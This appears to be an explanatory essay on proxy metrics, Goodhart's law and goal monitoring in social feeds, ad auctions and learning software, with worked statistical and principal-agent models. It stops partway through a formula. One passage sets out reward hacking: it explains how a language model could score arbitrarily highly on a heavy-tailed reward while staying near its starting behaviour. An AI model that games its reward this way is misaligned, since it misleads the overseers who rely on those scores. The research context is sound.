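# Optimisation strength and goal monitoring in organisations that run recommender systems, ad auctions and learning software

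## Proxies, goals and the three kinds of system compared

Social media feeds, online advertising auctions and mastery-learning software choose which post, advertisement or exercise a person sees next. The organisations that run them want outcomes that are hard to observe, such as a satisfied user, a sale that would not have happened without the ad, or knowledge that outlasts the lesson. Engineers therefore tune the software on a number that is easy to collect and usually moves with the outcome. Because the two can diverge, an organisation that pushes the number up needs a way to notice when the outcome stops following. It seems natural to monitor the outcome more closely when pushing harder, but how much more closely is far from obvious.

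Meta added a term to the formula that chooses the first posts shown in each Instagram session (a separate visit to the app). The term ranked a post higher when the model predicted that the viewer would spend longer on it than people do on average. Meta launched it because it raised the number of sessions by 0.066%, a result that a repeat test confirmed. Eight weeks later, Chen, Wang and colleagues compared users with and without the term (*Baseline and Incremental*, 2026). It still raised time spent in the feed by 0.218%, but its effect on sessions had shrunk to 0.009%, too small to distinguish from zero. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to retuning of the rest of the formula during those weeks.

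### The basic terms

The *goal* is the outcome an organisation says its system is for. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that engineers tune the system to raise in the goal's place. In the Instagram case, time spent was the proxy, and sessions were somewhat closer to the goal. Chen and colleagues treat sessions as the best available stand-in for daily active users, but a count of daily users is itself an imperfect measure of whether those people are glad they came. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that every metric is a proxy for something else. If so, nobody ever measures the goal itself, and the best an organisation can do is find a second measure that goes wrong for different reasons from the first.

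*Optimisation strength* is how hard the organisation works to improve the proxy. One can count the options a system searches or the experiments a company runs, or measure how far a model's behaviour has moved from its starting point. On X (formerly Twitter), each new request for a feed gathers a few thousand posts and shows 35 of them, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that goes through the code X has released. Picking 35 posts from a few thousand is stronger optimisation than picking 35 from a hundred. Instagram searches over formulas as well as posts, and it can try a new ranking term quickly because adding one is a configuration change that ships in hours. *Over-optimisation* means improving a proxy past the point where the goal stops improving and begins to fall. The Instagram term shows no sign of over-optimisation, since sessions stayed flat.

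*Goal monitoring* means measuring the goal independently of the proxy, often and precisely enough to notice when the two diverge. In the 2000s, for example, the English health service had a target for waits in emergency departments. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients, 69% said they had been. Thomas and Uminsky, who take the case from a study by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, list some of the ways hospitals met the target, such as keeping patients queuing in ambulances. Gaming may not explain the whole 21-point gap, since patients misremember waits, but finding the gap required a source other than the official figures.

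Closing a gap requires *authority to act*, which is the power of those who find a problem to change or stop the system, within any limit on the revenue or usage they may give up. Meta launched another Instagram term that raised a measure of interest in posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.63% and cut time spent in the feed by 0.118%. Someone there evidently had permission to give up that much time. Companies often write such limits down as *guardrail metrics*, quantities that a change must not worsen beyond a set amount, even if it improves the proxy.

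### How a feed ranks posts

*Engagement* is the industry's word for what users do on a platform, such as clicking, watching, replying and sharing. A feed-ranking system predicts several kinds of engagement for each candidate post and adds the predictions up. Leaving aside some extra multiplication, Chen and colleagues give Instagram's formula as a weighted sum:

score = (weight 1 × prediction 1) + (weight 2 × prediction 2) + …

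Each prediction concerns one action by one viewer on one post, such as the probability that the viewer will like it. Each weight sets how much that action counts. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that LinkedIn's feed does the same with a range of actions, including a long look at a post and a "contribution", meaning a like, comment or share.

X's weights are public. The company released the working values on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian security news site. JOPR lists a like at 0.5 and a reply at 5, among about sixty predictions in all. An earlier published version of the formula gave a like the same 0.5 but a reply 13.5, the figures that *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) uses in a simulation of the feed. Take two invented posts and, for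 simplicity, only these two actions:

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a like | 20% | 6% |
| Predicted probability of a reply | 1% | 2% |
| Score with a reply weight of 5 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Score with a reply weight of 13.5 | 0.235 | 0.30 |

Post A initially scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 and Post B scores 0.5 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.13, so the viewer sees A first. Raising the reply weight from 5 to 13.5 puts B first, even though the viewer's tastes and the model's predictions stay the same. The order flips at a weight of 7.

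Adjustments after the sum can have the same effect. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author. This would lower A's score from 0.15 to about 0.11 and put A behind B even at the lower reply weight. If B is an original post and its author and the viewer follow each other, the reply weight becomes 20 and B's score rises to 0.43.

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, so a weight reflects both the importance the platform gives an action and how often the action happens. X's weight for a report is negative and 468 times the size of its weight for a like. Some people took this to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, but JOPR points out that reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a large multiplier to have any effect.

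Data on user behaviour cannot determine whether a reply should have a weight of 5 or 13.5. Somebody has to choose, or leave the choice to another optimiser, as Meta does. It tunes Instagram's weights against a few headline metrics with an automatic procedure that tries settings on live users and uses the results to pick the next settings, so the weights keep changing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted of the earlier release that platforms change their weights frequently, and that the published file had already changed once since it came out. A check on the feed may therefore be out of date within months.

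### How an advertising auction picks a winner

Each time Facebook has a slot to fill, it holds an auction among the ads competing for that user. Facebook has told advertisers that an ad's "total value", the quantity that decides the auction, "isn't how much an advertiser is willing to pay us", as *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) quotes it. The formula, as *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) sets it out, is:

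total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants, such as a click or a purchase. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will take that action. Ad quality comes from a model that combines users' feedback, including how often they hide the ad, with predictions from the ad's image and text.

Suppose a shoe shop bids 10 dollars per purchase, Facebook's model gives the user a 1% chance of buying, and the quality term is worth 2 cents. The total value is 10 + 2 = 12 cents. A bookshop bids 6 dollars, but the model puts the chance of a purchase at 2.5% and the quality term at 1 cent, which makes 15 + 1 = 16 cents. The bookshop wins with the lower bid. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) notes that Facebook's own description of the auction allows for this. *Close Enough?* (2022) describes the auction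 as a modified second-price auction, in which the winner pays the minimum it would have needed to win. The bookshop needed to match 12 cents, so it pays about 4.40 dollars per purchase (4.40 × 0.025 = 11 cents, plus 1 for quality).

But the bookshop wants the *incremental effect*, which is the sales that would not have happened without the ad. Suppose four in five of the predicted book buyers and half of the predicted shoe buyers would have bought anyway. Each ad then causes a purchase with a probability of 0.5%. With the same bids and quality terms, the shoe shop's total value would be 7 cents and the bookshop's 4, so the shoe shop would have won the auction. The formula has no term for the incremental effect. Facebook even sets many of the bids itself, based on the advertiser's budget and strategy, so all three inputs can come from the platform's own models. An advertiser that wants to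 know whether its ads work has to find out another way.

### How learning software decides that a pupil knows something

Mastery-learning software breaks a subject into small skills and estimates the probability that each pupil knows each one. A correct answer raises the estimate and a wrong answer lowers it, through equations that allow for lucky guesses and careless slips. The pupil gets more exercises on a skill until the estimate passes the *mastery threshold*, when the software counts the skill as mastered and moves the pupil on to the next one.

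This proxy seems closer to its goal than a click is. A click is behaviour that tends to go with satisfaction, whereas the estimate is an attempt to measure knowledge, which is what the teacher cares about. But it is an estimate of what the pupil knows today, on the kind of questions the software asks, often just after practice on the same skill. The teacher cannot tell from the pupil's answers in the session whether the pupil could still do the problem in June, or on paper.

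### Whose goals, and how long they take to show

| System | Proxy, and when the operator can read it | Goals, and whose they are | When the goal shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | Likes, replies, seconds of viewing: within seconds | User: time they are glad to have spent. Platform: return visits and advertising income | Weeks to years |
| Ad auction | Clicks: within seconds. Purchases: hours or days | Advertiser: sales the ad caused. Platform: income, and users who stay. User: ads that are useful and honest | Weeks to months |
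| Learning software | Estimated probability of knowing a skill: after each answer | Pupil: lasting knowledge. School: progress and exam results. Developer: schools that keep using the product | Months to years |

The goals in a single row can conflict, and then no proxy can track all of them, so the organisation has to specify which goal it means before it can monitor it. Facebook's ad delivery serves both the advertiser's chosen objective and the platform's own, such as the time users spend there (*On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, 2024). LinkedIn says its mission is to make professionals more productive and successful, but the key metrics in its feed experiments are time spent and the volume of likes, comments and reshares. Education may be the hardest case. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) lists satisfaction with life, fitness for future jobs, curiosity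 and informed citizenship among the aims of education. He observes that these aims are long-term and often conflict, and that the people who set priorities seldom discuss them.

The obvious way to learn what a feed's users want is to ask them. Their answers are *stated preferences*, as opposed to preferences inferred from their behaviour. In X's code, a survey can appear in the twelfth slot of the feed. However, surveys reach fewer people than the ranking model's behavioural data covers, and users answering today cannot report how the next six months will turn out.

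Slow outcomes also tend to be noisy, because much besides the ranking affects them. Chen and colleagues gave each version of Instagram's formula 3% of live traffic and measured for a week. Even in an experiment that large, the margin of error on sessions was about 0.02 percentage points either way, while the largest differences they were looking for were about 0.05. They found statistically significant gains in 12 of 16 comparisons on the behaviours the terms were meant to change directly, such as time spent, but in only 5 of 10 on sessions. The proxy can be measured with every scroll, and LinkedIn retrains its ranking model on new data every day, so an optimiser can take many steps before anyone has one good measurement of the goal.

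Organisations try to deal with the delay with the help of a *surrogate*, a short-term measure used to predict a long-term outcome. A surrogate is still a proxy and can fail in the same ways as the others.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law, the idea that pressure spoils a measure, comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks in several countries had looked for quantities with a stable relation to inflation and made them targets. According to Thomas and Uminsky, in most cases the relation then broke down. Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."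 Strathern's wording makes the failure sound instant and total, whereas Goodhart described a tendency under pressure, which leaves open how much pressure a measure can take before it fails.

Campbell's law, which is about people, comes from the social scientist Donald Campbell. He argued that the more weight a society gives a quantitative indicator in its decisions, the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim credits Campbell with noticing the problem before Goodhart did, although the text Manheim cites dates from 1979. When American states later began to judge teachers by pupils' test scores, for example, teachers and principals in several states altered the scores. Some teachers who had not cheated then looked worse when they inherited pupils whose scores had been altered.

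Neither law explains how the failure happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

An imperfect measure is enough to cause regressional failure. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, picking the options with the highest proxy also favours those with the luckiest noise, so the goal comes out lower than the proxy indicated. This is common in experiments on feeds. Chen and colleagues' six experiments produced 270 readings, of which about fourteen would have looked significant by chance alone, and a company that launches the changes with the highest readings will launch some of those flukes. This may also explain part of the drop in the opening case, since changes are launched because their readings are high, and those readings therefore tend to overstate the effect. The repeat test makes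 it less likely that luck explains the whole drop. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable. It is also the mildest, since in the simple model harder selection still improves the goal, though by less than it appears to.

The auction that favours people who were going to buy anyway is a case of regressional failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, although in ordinary speech it is a confusion of cause and effect. The platform has selected certain users without changing anything about them, and their existing intention to buy adds a potentially very large amount of noise to the proxy.

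Extremal failure happens when optimisation carries the system outside the range in which anyone has observed the proxy and the goal together. Google took hours of viewing on YouTube as a sign of viewers' satisfaction, which is reasonable for ordinary amounts of viewing. Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer at the company, has said that the system came to reward conspiracy videos, because a viewer convinced that all other media are lying keeps watching YouTube. This is one former insider's account and does not establish how many viewers were affected, but it fits the pattern of extremal failure, in which more hours stop indicating more satisfaction beyond the range the designers had examined. Old data cannot reveal such a change, so an organisation that validated its proxy only once, before it began optimising, has no protection against it.

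In causal failure, the organisation changes something that moves the proxy but not the goal. For example, if a developer of learning software makes the hints more generous, pupils answer more questions correctly, the estimates of their knowledge rise and more skills pass the mastery threshold, but nobody learns anything extra. Correct answers were good evidence of knowledge until the change made them less reliable. This failure requires neither extreme values nor much noise, so a modest, well-meant redesign can cause it.

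Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. People who want an audience buy fake clicks and followers to climb the recommendations, and Thomas and Uminsky describe marketplaces that sell them. In education, essay-grading programs used in at least 22 American states gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish containing enough sophisticated words. They also marked essays by students from mainland China higher than expert human graders did, which suggests that some of the students were using memorised passages. Optimisation by the organisation makes this worse even if its engineers are careful, because the more the proxy decides, the more outsiders gain by faking it. Publishing a formula's weights, as X has done, lets outsiders check it but also shows them what to fake. Manheim's suggested defences include keeping a metric secret, randomising it, or choosing it only after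 the behaviour has taken place, all of which reduce trust. If a goal measure is publicly known and decides whose posts or ads get seen, people will try to fake it too, just as they do the proxy it was supposed to check.

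## Theory: how the gap between proxy and goal grows with optimisation

Of the four failures that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, the mildest is the one in which selection favours lucky noise, and it is also the easiest to calculate. Suppose an organisation has n options, such as n versions of a ranking formula. Each option has a goal value that nobody can see and a proxy value that the organisation can read:

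proxy = goal + error

Assume that the goal and the error are independent and that each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An option with a goal value of 1 is one standard deviation better than average. The organisation launches the option with the highest proxy value.

### The best of n options

The proxy is the sum of the goal and an independent error, each with a variance of 1, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected proxy is about 3.5. Because the goal and the error have the same distribution, each contributes half of this on average. The winner's expected goal is therefore about 1.8, and the proxy overstates it by about 1.8 on average.

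| Options searched | Winner's expected proxy | Winner's expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Searching harder never hurts in this model, but a hundred times as many options improve the goal by only about half. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule that, when the number of options n is large, the proxy's gain grows in proportion to √(2 ln n), and the goal's share of that gain is the square of the correlation between proxy and goal. The correlation here is 0.71, so the share is a half. The overestimate grows in step with the goal, so an organisation that takes its readings at face value increasingly overestimates its performance even as that performance improves.

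If engineers make the proxy more accurate by halving the standard deviation of its error, the goal's share rises to 80% and the best of 100 options has an expected goal value of 2.2. With the noisier proxy, they would have to search about 800 options to reach the same expected value.

The goal and the error can even be correlated without spoiling this result, provided that they stay jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give the formula. Call the variance of the goal a, the variance of the error b and their covariance c. If the organisation keeps only options whose proxy exceeds a high threshold m, their average goal is approximately

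m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this equals one half, as before. The average goal can fall only if a + c, the covariance between the goal and the proxy, is negative. So under joint normality, a proxy that is positively correlated with the goal at the outset never becomes harmful, however strongly anyone optimises it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the *benign* form of Goodhart's law because the goal keeps improving even though the correlation between proxy and goal weakens among the options that survive selection. In the simple model, the correlation is 0.71 over all options, 0.30 among the top 1% by proxy and 0.22 among the top 0.01%. The survivors have similar proxy values, so the proxy no longer distinguishes them. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on language models for legal reasoning, proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true scores over a moving window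 and treating a drift towards zero as a sign that the proxy has failed. This sign is unreliable because the same drift can occur in the benign case.

### Why the tails of the error decide

The comforting result depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. A proxy of 6 could come from a goal and an error of at least 3 each, which has a probability of about 1 in 550,000. It could also come from an average option with an error of at least 6, but that probability is about 1 in a billion. An option with a very high proxy therefore nearly always has both a high goal value and a large positive error.

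A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve falls. In a power law, for example, each doubling of an error's size might make it eight times rarer. If errors of at least 10 have a probability of 1 in 1,000, errors of at least 20 have a probability of 1 in 8,000. Because the goal and the error are independent, the probability that both are at least 10 would be only 1 in a million, even if the goal had an equally heavy tail. One huge value is therefore far more likely than two large ones. If the goal's own tail is thin, the huge value is almost certainly the error, and since the error is unrelated to the goal, the winner is about as good as an option picked at random.

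The goal can rise at first and fall later, as in this invented example. Suppose the proxy equals the goal, except that a logging fault adds 10 to the proxy score of one option in every thousand. A search of 100 options usually contains no faulty one, and the winner's expected goal value is 2.3. A search of 3,000 contains about three faulty options, one of which nearly always wins, and the expected goal value drops to 0.9. With 10,000 options it recovers to 1.5, because the search now picks the best of about ten faulty options. If the error is heavy-tailed, the goal value does not recover in this way, because a wider search keeps finding larger errors.

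El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove how stricter selection affects the goal under several combinations of tails for the goal and error distributions. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation has no effect on the goal and *strong* when it harms the goal. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the law is weak: the average goal rises and then stays flat. If the error follows a power law, the law is strong: the average goal rises, then falls to the average of the unselected options, and for a time the proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top options. This happens because power-law errors that pass a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. An option with a poor goal value needs a larger error to be selected, so on average it overshoots by more and ends up with a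 higher proxy value than an option with a better goal value.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the goal has a finite mean and a tail sufficiently thinner than the error's, the average goal value returns to its unoptimised level as selection on the proxy gets stronger. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this case, since the organisation ends up where it would have been without optimising. They also prove that selection can raise the average goal value without limit if the goal has no upper limit and the error is independent of the goal, with a tail that thins out faster than an exponential.

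How soon optimising the proxy starts to harm the goal also depends on the tails of the goal and of the proxy's error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that, when proxy and goal have a correlation of ρ, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1). By this rule, a correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require 0.99995. X's feed keeps roughly 1% of the posts it gathers, and no measure of user satisfaction is likely to correlate that closely with the goal. But the rule comes from cases with a bounded goal and a heavy-tailed error. In one of their examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, the harm begins only at about the top one in four million, although the ratio of noise to signal would put the rule's limit at about one in 256. With normal errors, the harm never begins. The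 overall correlation, which validation studies usually report, does not show which of these cases applies.

Heavy tails also undermine a common measure of optimisation strength, which is how far a language model has moved from its original behaviour. Engineers who train a model to earn a high score often penalise this distance. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed, a model can stay arbitrarily close to its starting point and reach an arbitrarily high average score without doing any better at the goal, by very occasionally producing an output whose score is enormously too high. A small distance therefore does not prove that the optimisation was weak.

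### When the error depends on the goal

If the proxy's error is independent of the goal, selecting on the proxy cannot push the average goal below its starting point. But the posts that a click count overrates the most may well be the bad ones, and without independence the average goal can fall much further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has its heaviest tail where the goal is worst. Strict selection then favours the worst options, and the average goal falls without limit.

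Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption and define the strong and weak forms slightly differently. Their strong form requires the goal to fall to its lowest possible value, while a return to the average counts as weak. In their example of the strong form, the goal is thin-tailed, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when the goal is small. The goal falls faster in this example when the error's tail is thinner, whereas thicker tails do more harm when errors are independent.

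Thin-tailed error does not guarantee that the goal keeps rising as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal is normally distributed. The error is also normal, with a standard deviation of 2, for options with a goal value between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every goal value and has no heavy tail, yet nearly all the options with the very highest proxy values have a goal value of at most 1.

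El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a toy recommender, in which dependence arises because the system changes its user. The user's taste drifts towards what they have already seen, and the designers underestimate this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the satisfaction the designers predict has a correlation of 0.8 with actual satisfaction, which would look respectable in a validation study. The best candidate reaches an actual satisfaction of 56,539 on the simulation's scale, but the candidate with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, reaches only 986. This is one contrived set-up, and they do not treat it as compelling evidence about real platforms. But the designers' mistake is easy to make, because a company that tests a ranking change on old data assumes that its users will not change.

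### A proxy that leaves something out

So far the proxy has been a noisy measure of the whole goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a proxy that measures some parts of the goal perfectly and omits the rest. In their model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The optimiser changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

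If this process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

This need not be bad overall, because the gains might outweigh the losses. The main theorem therefore adds two conditions. The first, compactness, means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical conditions, guarantee this. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under these conditions, the goal's value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designer put into the proxy.

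They illustrate this with a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of all four, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The path below starts from invented values and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Goal |
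|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the best point | 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Most of the goal's decline comes at the end. The goal falls by 1.4 as the proxy rises from 10 to 13, then by another 4.4 as the proxy rises the final 1.1. Stopping early in the decline therefore limits the loss most, but the decline is also hardest to detect at that stage.

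One of the three remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive is to prevent the optimiser from changing the attributes that the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in the goal. Guardrail metrics do this only partially, because they protect only the attributes that someone measures.

Another solution is to update the proxy regularly. At each update, the designer includes the attributes that matter most at that moment relative to the resources they require. If the optimiser does not waste resources, this guarantees improvement within some distance of the current state. That distance limits the product of the system's speed and the time between updates, so a system that changes the world twice as fast needs updates twice as often. If the optimiser could waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue, and the only safe policy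 would be to switch it off at once.

The third remedy combines the other two. The proxy consists of the attributes that currently matter most and least, everything else stays fixed, and the designer updates the proxy regularly. This process converges on the best possible state.

### The case for using proxies anyway

A company could hardly rank a feed without proxies, and a crude measure may serve users better than chronological order. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that proxies have such advantages and asks when maximising them leads to bad outcomes. Despite its title, much of the paper shows that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is weaker than it looks.

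In Neth's example, the goal is x + y, where x and y are two attributes, say happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. The proxy is x alone. Maximising it leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), where the total was 6, but a slight gain for someone who started at (2, 2), where it was 4, even though beauty has fallen to zero. The theorem's conclusion holds only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, which may not be possible. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail in such cases too.

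Neth proposes replacing compactness with a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute that the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully optimising the proxy must then make things worse than they are now. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications will end up worse off if no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing the work it now publishes.

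Neth separates loss relative to doing nothing from loss relative to the best possible outcome. From (2, 2), maximising the proxy beats doing nothing by 0.25 but falls 2.4 short of the best possible total of 6.6. In Neth's model, measuring and maximising the real goal is worthwhile only if it costs less than this shortfall, so using a poor proxy can be sensible when the goal is expensive enough to measure.

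All these results also concern the long run, and organisations stop optimising well before it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that an optimiser with a fixed proxy and exact knowledge of how its environment works does worse than a policy chosen with no information, unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the goal. The proof makes the harsh assumption that the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of the others. The paper also gives a partial defence of limited optimisation, called Goldilocks' law. Even a tiny amount of information about the goal allows some proxy, optimised with some limited strength, to beat the starting point, as long as policies that look equally good beforehand sometimes differ in actual value. The proof establishes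 only that such a strength exists, and finding it requires measurements of the goal.

### Which conditions an organisation could test

Companies cannot fully verify Compactness or Actual Balance, because both are claims about worlds that nobody has observed. But a company can check whether the omitted attributes it knows how to measure fall as the proxy rises.

The behaviour of the error is easier to study, provided the organisation measures the goal on options the proxy has selected as well as on random ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a proxy needs validating under the selection pressure it will face, though it notes that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the goal. In the best-of-n model, for example, a company could measure the goal for the best of 10, the best of 100 and the best of 1,000 options, repeating each search often enough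 to average out luck. If the errors are normal and independent, the gains should be in the ratio 1.1 to 1.8 to 2.3. Gains that level off or reverse would point to heavy tails or to an error that depends on the goal. The company could then search less widely without knowing which was the cause.

Looking at the tails directly takes less work but is less conclusive. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with models trained to predict human preferences, then examined the scores using probability plots and the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for how heavy a tail is. The scores looked mostly thin-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. But random samples seldom reach the extremes that an optimiser will find. Over-optimisation has also occurred in laboratory experiments with similar scoring models, and Kwa and colleagues think this is because the error and the goal are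 not independent.

Neth's preferred remedy, which requires the least knowledge, is to optimise until the goal starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. Neth notes that it can be hard to tell even whether the goal is rising or falling, because effects may be delayed and other events may affect the goal at the same time. A holdout, a randomly chosen group of users kept on an older version, separates the effect of the optimisation from the effects of those other events, but only for effects that appear while the holdout lasts. Neth also mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that an institution has reasons to continue optimising after it knows that the proxy is failing.

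## Theory: how much checking a given strength of optimisation calls for

Neth's remedy, optimising until the goal starts to fall, works only if the organisation keeps measuring the goal, and good measurement is expensive. Economists have studied a similar problem in setting pay. An employer (the *principal*) cannot see how hard a worker (the *agent*) tries, so it bases part of the worker's pay on a measure of output that also depends on luck. A higher bonus rate makes the worker try harder to raise the measure, so the rate is a kind of optimisation strength. The employer can also spend money on a more accurate measure.

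### The monitoring intensity principle

In their 1992 textbook *Economics, Organization and Management*, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts connected the decision of how strongly to tie pay to a measure with the decision of how much to spend on monitoring. MacKie-Mason (2008), in *Incentive Pay*, a set of lecture slides on their model, states that organisations should spend more on monitoring when pay depends more strongly on the measure.

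The rule follows from the standard model of incentive pay, as Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets it out. Measured output is the agent's effort a plus a random error with an average of 0 and a variance of V. The agent receives a salary plus b dollars for each unit of measured output. The error therefore makes pay uncertain, with a variance of b²V, and an agent with risk aversion r would give up ½rb²V of average pay to be rid of the uncertainty. If effort costs the agent c(a), the employer and the agent together gain

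a − c(a) − ½rb²V

The salary drops out because it only moves money between them. Now let M(V) be the cost of getting the variance down to V, which is higher for a smaller V, and subtract it:

a − c(a) − ½rb²V − M(V)

The agent works up to the point where a little more effort would cost as much as the bonus it earns. Effort therefore depends on b but not on V, and for a given b only the last two terms matter. Reducing the variance by one unit saves ½rb² and costs −M′(V), where M′ is the (negative) slope of the cost curve. The employer should keep buying precision until the two are equal:

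−M′(V) = ½rb²

Doubling the bonus rate quadruples the value of a given reduction in variance. Suppose a salesperson's measured sales have an error with a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, and the salesperson's risk aversion, r, is 0.0001 per dollar. At a commission of 10%, the risk costs 200 dollars a year, so an accounting system that halved the variance would be worth 100 dollars a year. At a commission of 50%, the same system would be worth 2,500 dollars a year.

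The total budget need not rise that fast. If the employer gets precision by averaging independent readings at a fixed price each, the best number of readings is proportional to the bonus rate b. Doubling b then only doubles the spending on measurement, because the first readings have already removed much of the error.

Software has no aversion to risk, but the same algebra applies when an engineer changes a setting by b times a noisy measurement of what the goal would gain. An error in the measurement makes the change too large or too small by b times the error. If the goal falls away from its best point with curvature r, the error adds an average loss of ½rb²V, where V is the variance of the error.

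### When the strength is also a choice

So far the piece rate b has been fixed, but an employer can usually choose it. In *Performance Measurement Technologies and the Trade-off of Risk and Incentives* (Gürtler, 2007), the employer chooses b and decides whether to buy a better measure. A higher piece rate and a better measure each make the other more worthwhile. In Gürtler's main numerical example, the better measure costs 0.16 and cuts the error variance to a quarter. The last row below applies the same formulas to a much noisier job.

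| Standard deviation of the error | What the better measure is worth | Buy it for 0.16? | Best piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | No | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.166 | Yes | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.104 | No | 0.10 |

A moderate rise in noise makes the better measure worth buying, and the employer can then set stronger incentives than before. In the noisiest job, even the improved measure would be poor, so the employer does better to save the money and set a very weak incentive. An organisation whose goal is hard to measure can therefore either measure more or optimise less strongly, and which is cheaper depends on how good the measurement could become.

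There is little evidence for these models. They predict weaker incentives where results are more uncertain, but Canice Prendergast, in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), found that the data suggested the opposite. Prendergast argues that firms in uncertain settings leave more decisions to workers and then pay them by results to keep them in check. Gürtler suggests that uncertainty leads firms to buy better measures, which let them use stronger incentives, but knew of no study that had tested this directly.

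A more basic limitation of the monitoring intensity principle is that it covers only noisy measures of the right thing, because V is the variance of an error that averages zero. If a company wants satisfied users but rewards clicks, it can count every click perfectly and still fail to satisfy users.

### Tasks that nobody can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs that an employer can measure only in part. Its main example is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which tests cover, and higher-order thinking, which the paper assumes no test can measure. Without a bonus, the teacher teaches some of both, but a bonus for test scores shifts effort towards basic skills.

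Even if the test measures basic skills without any error, the best reward for them is only

B₁ − s × B₂

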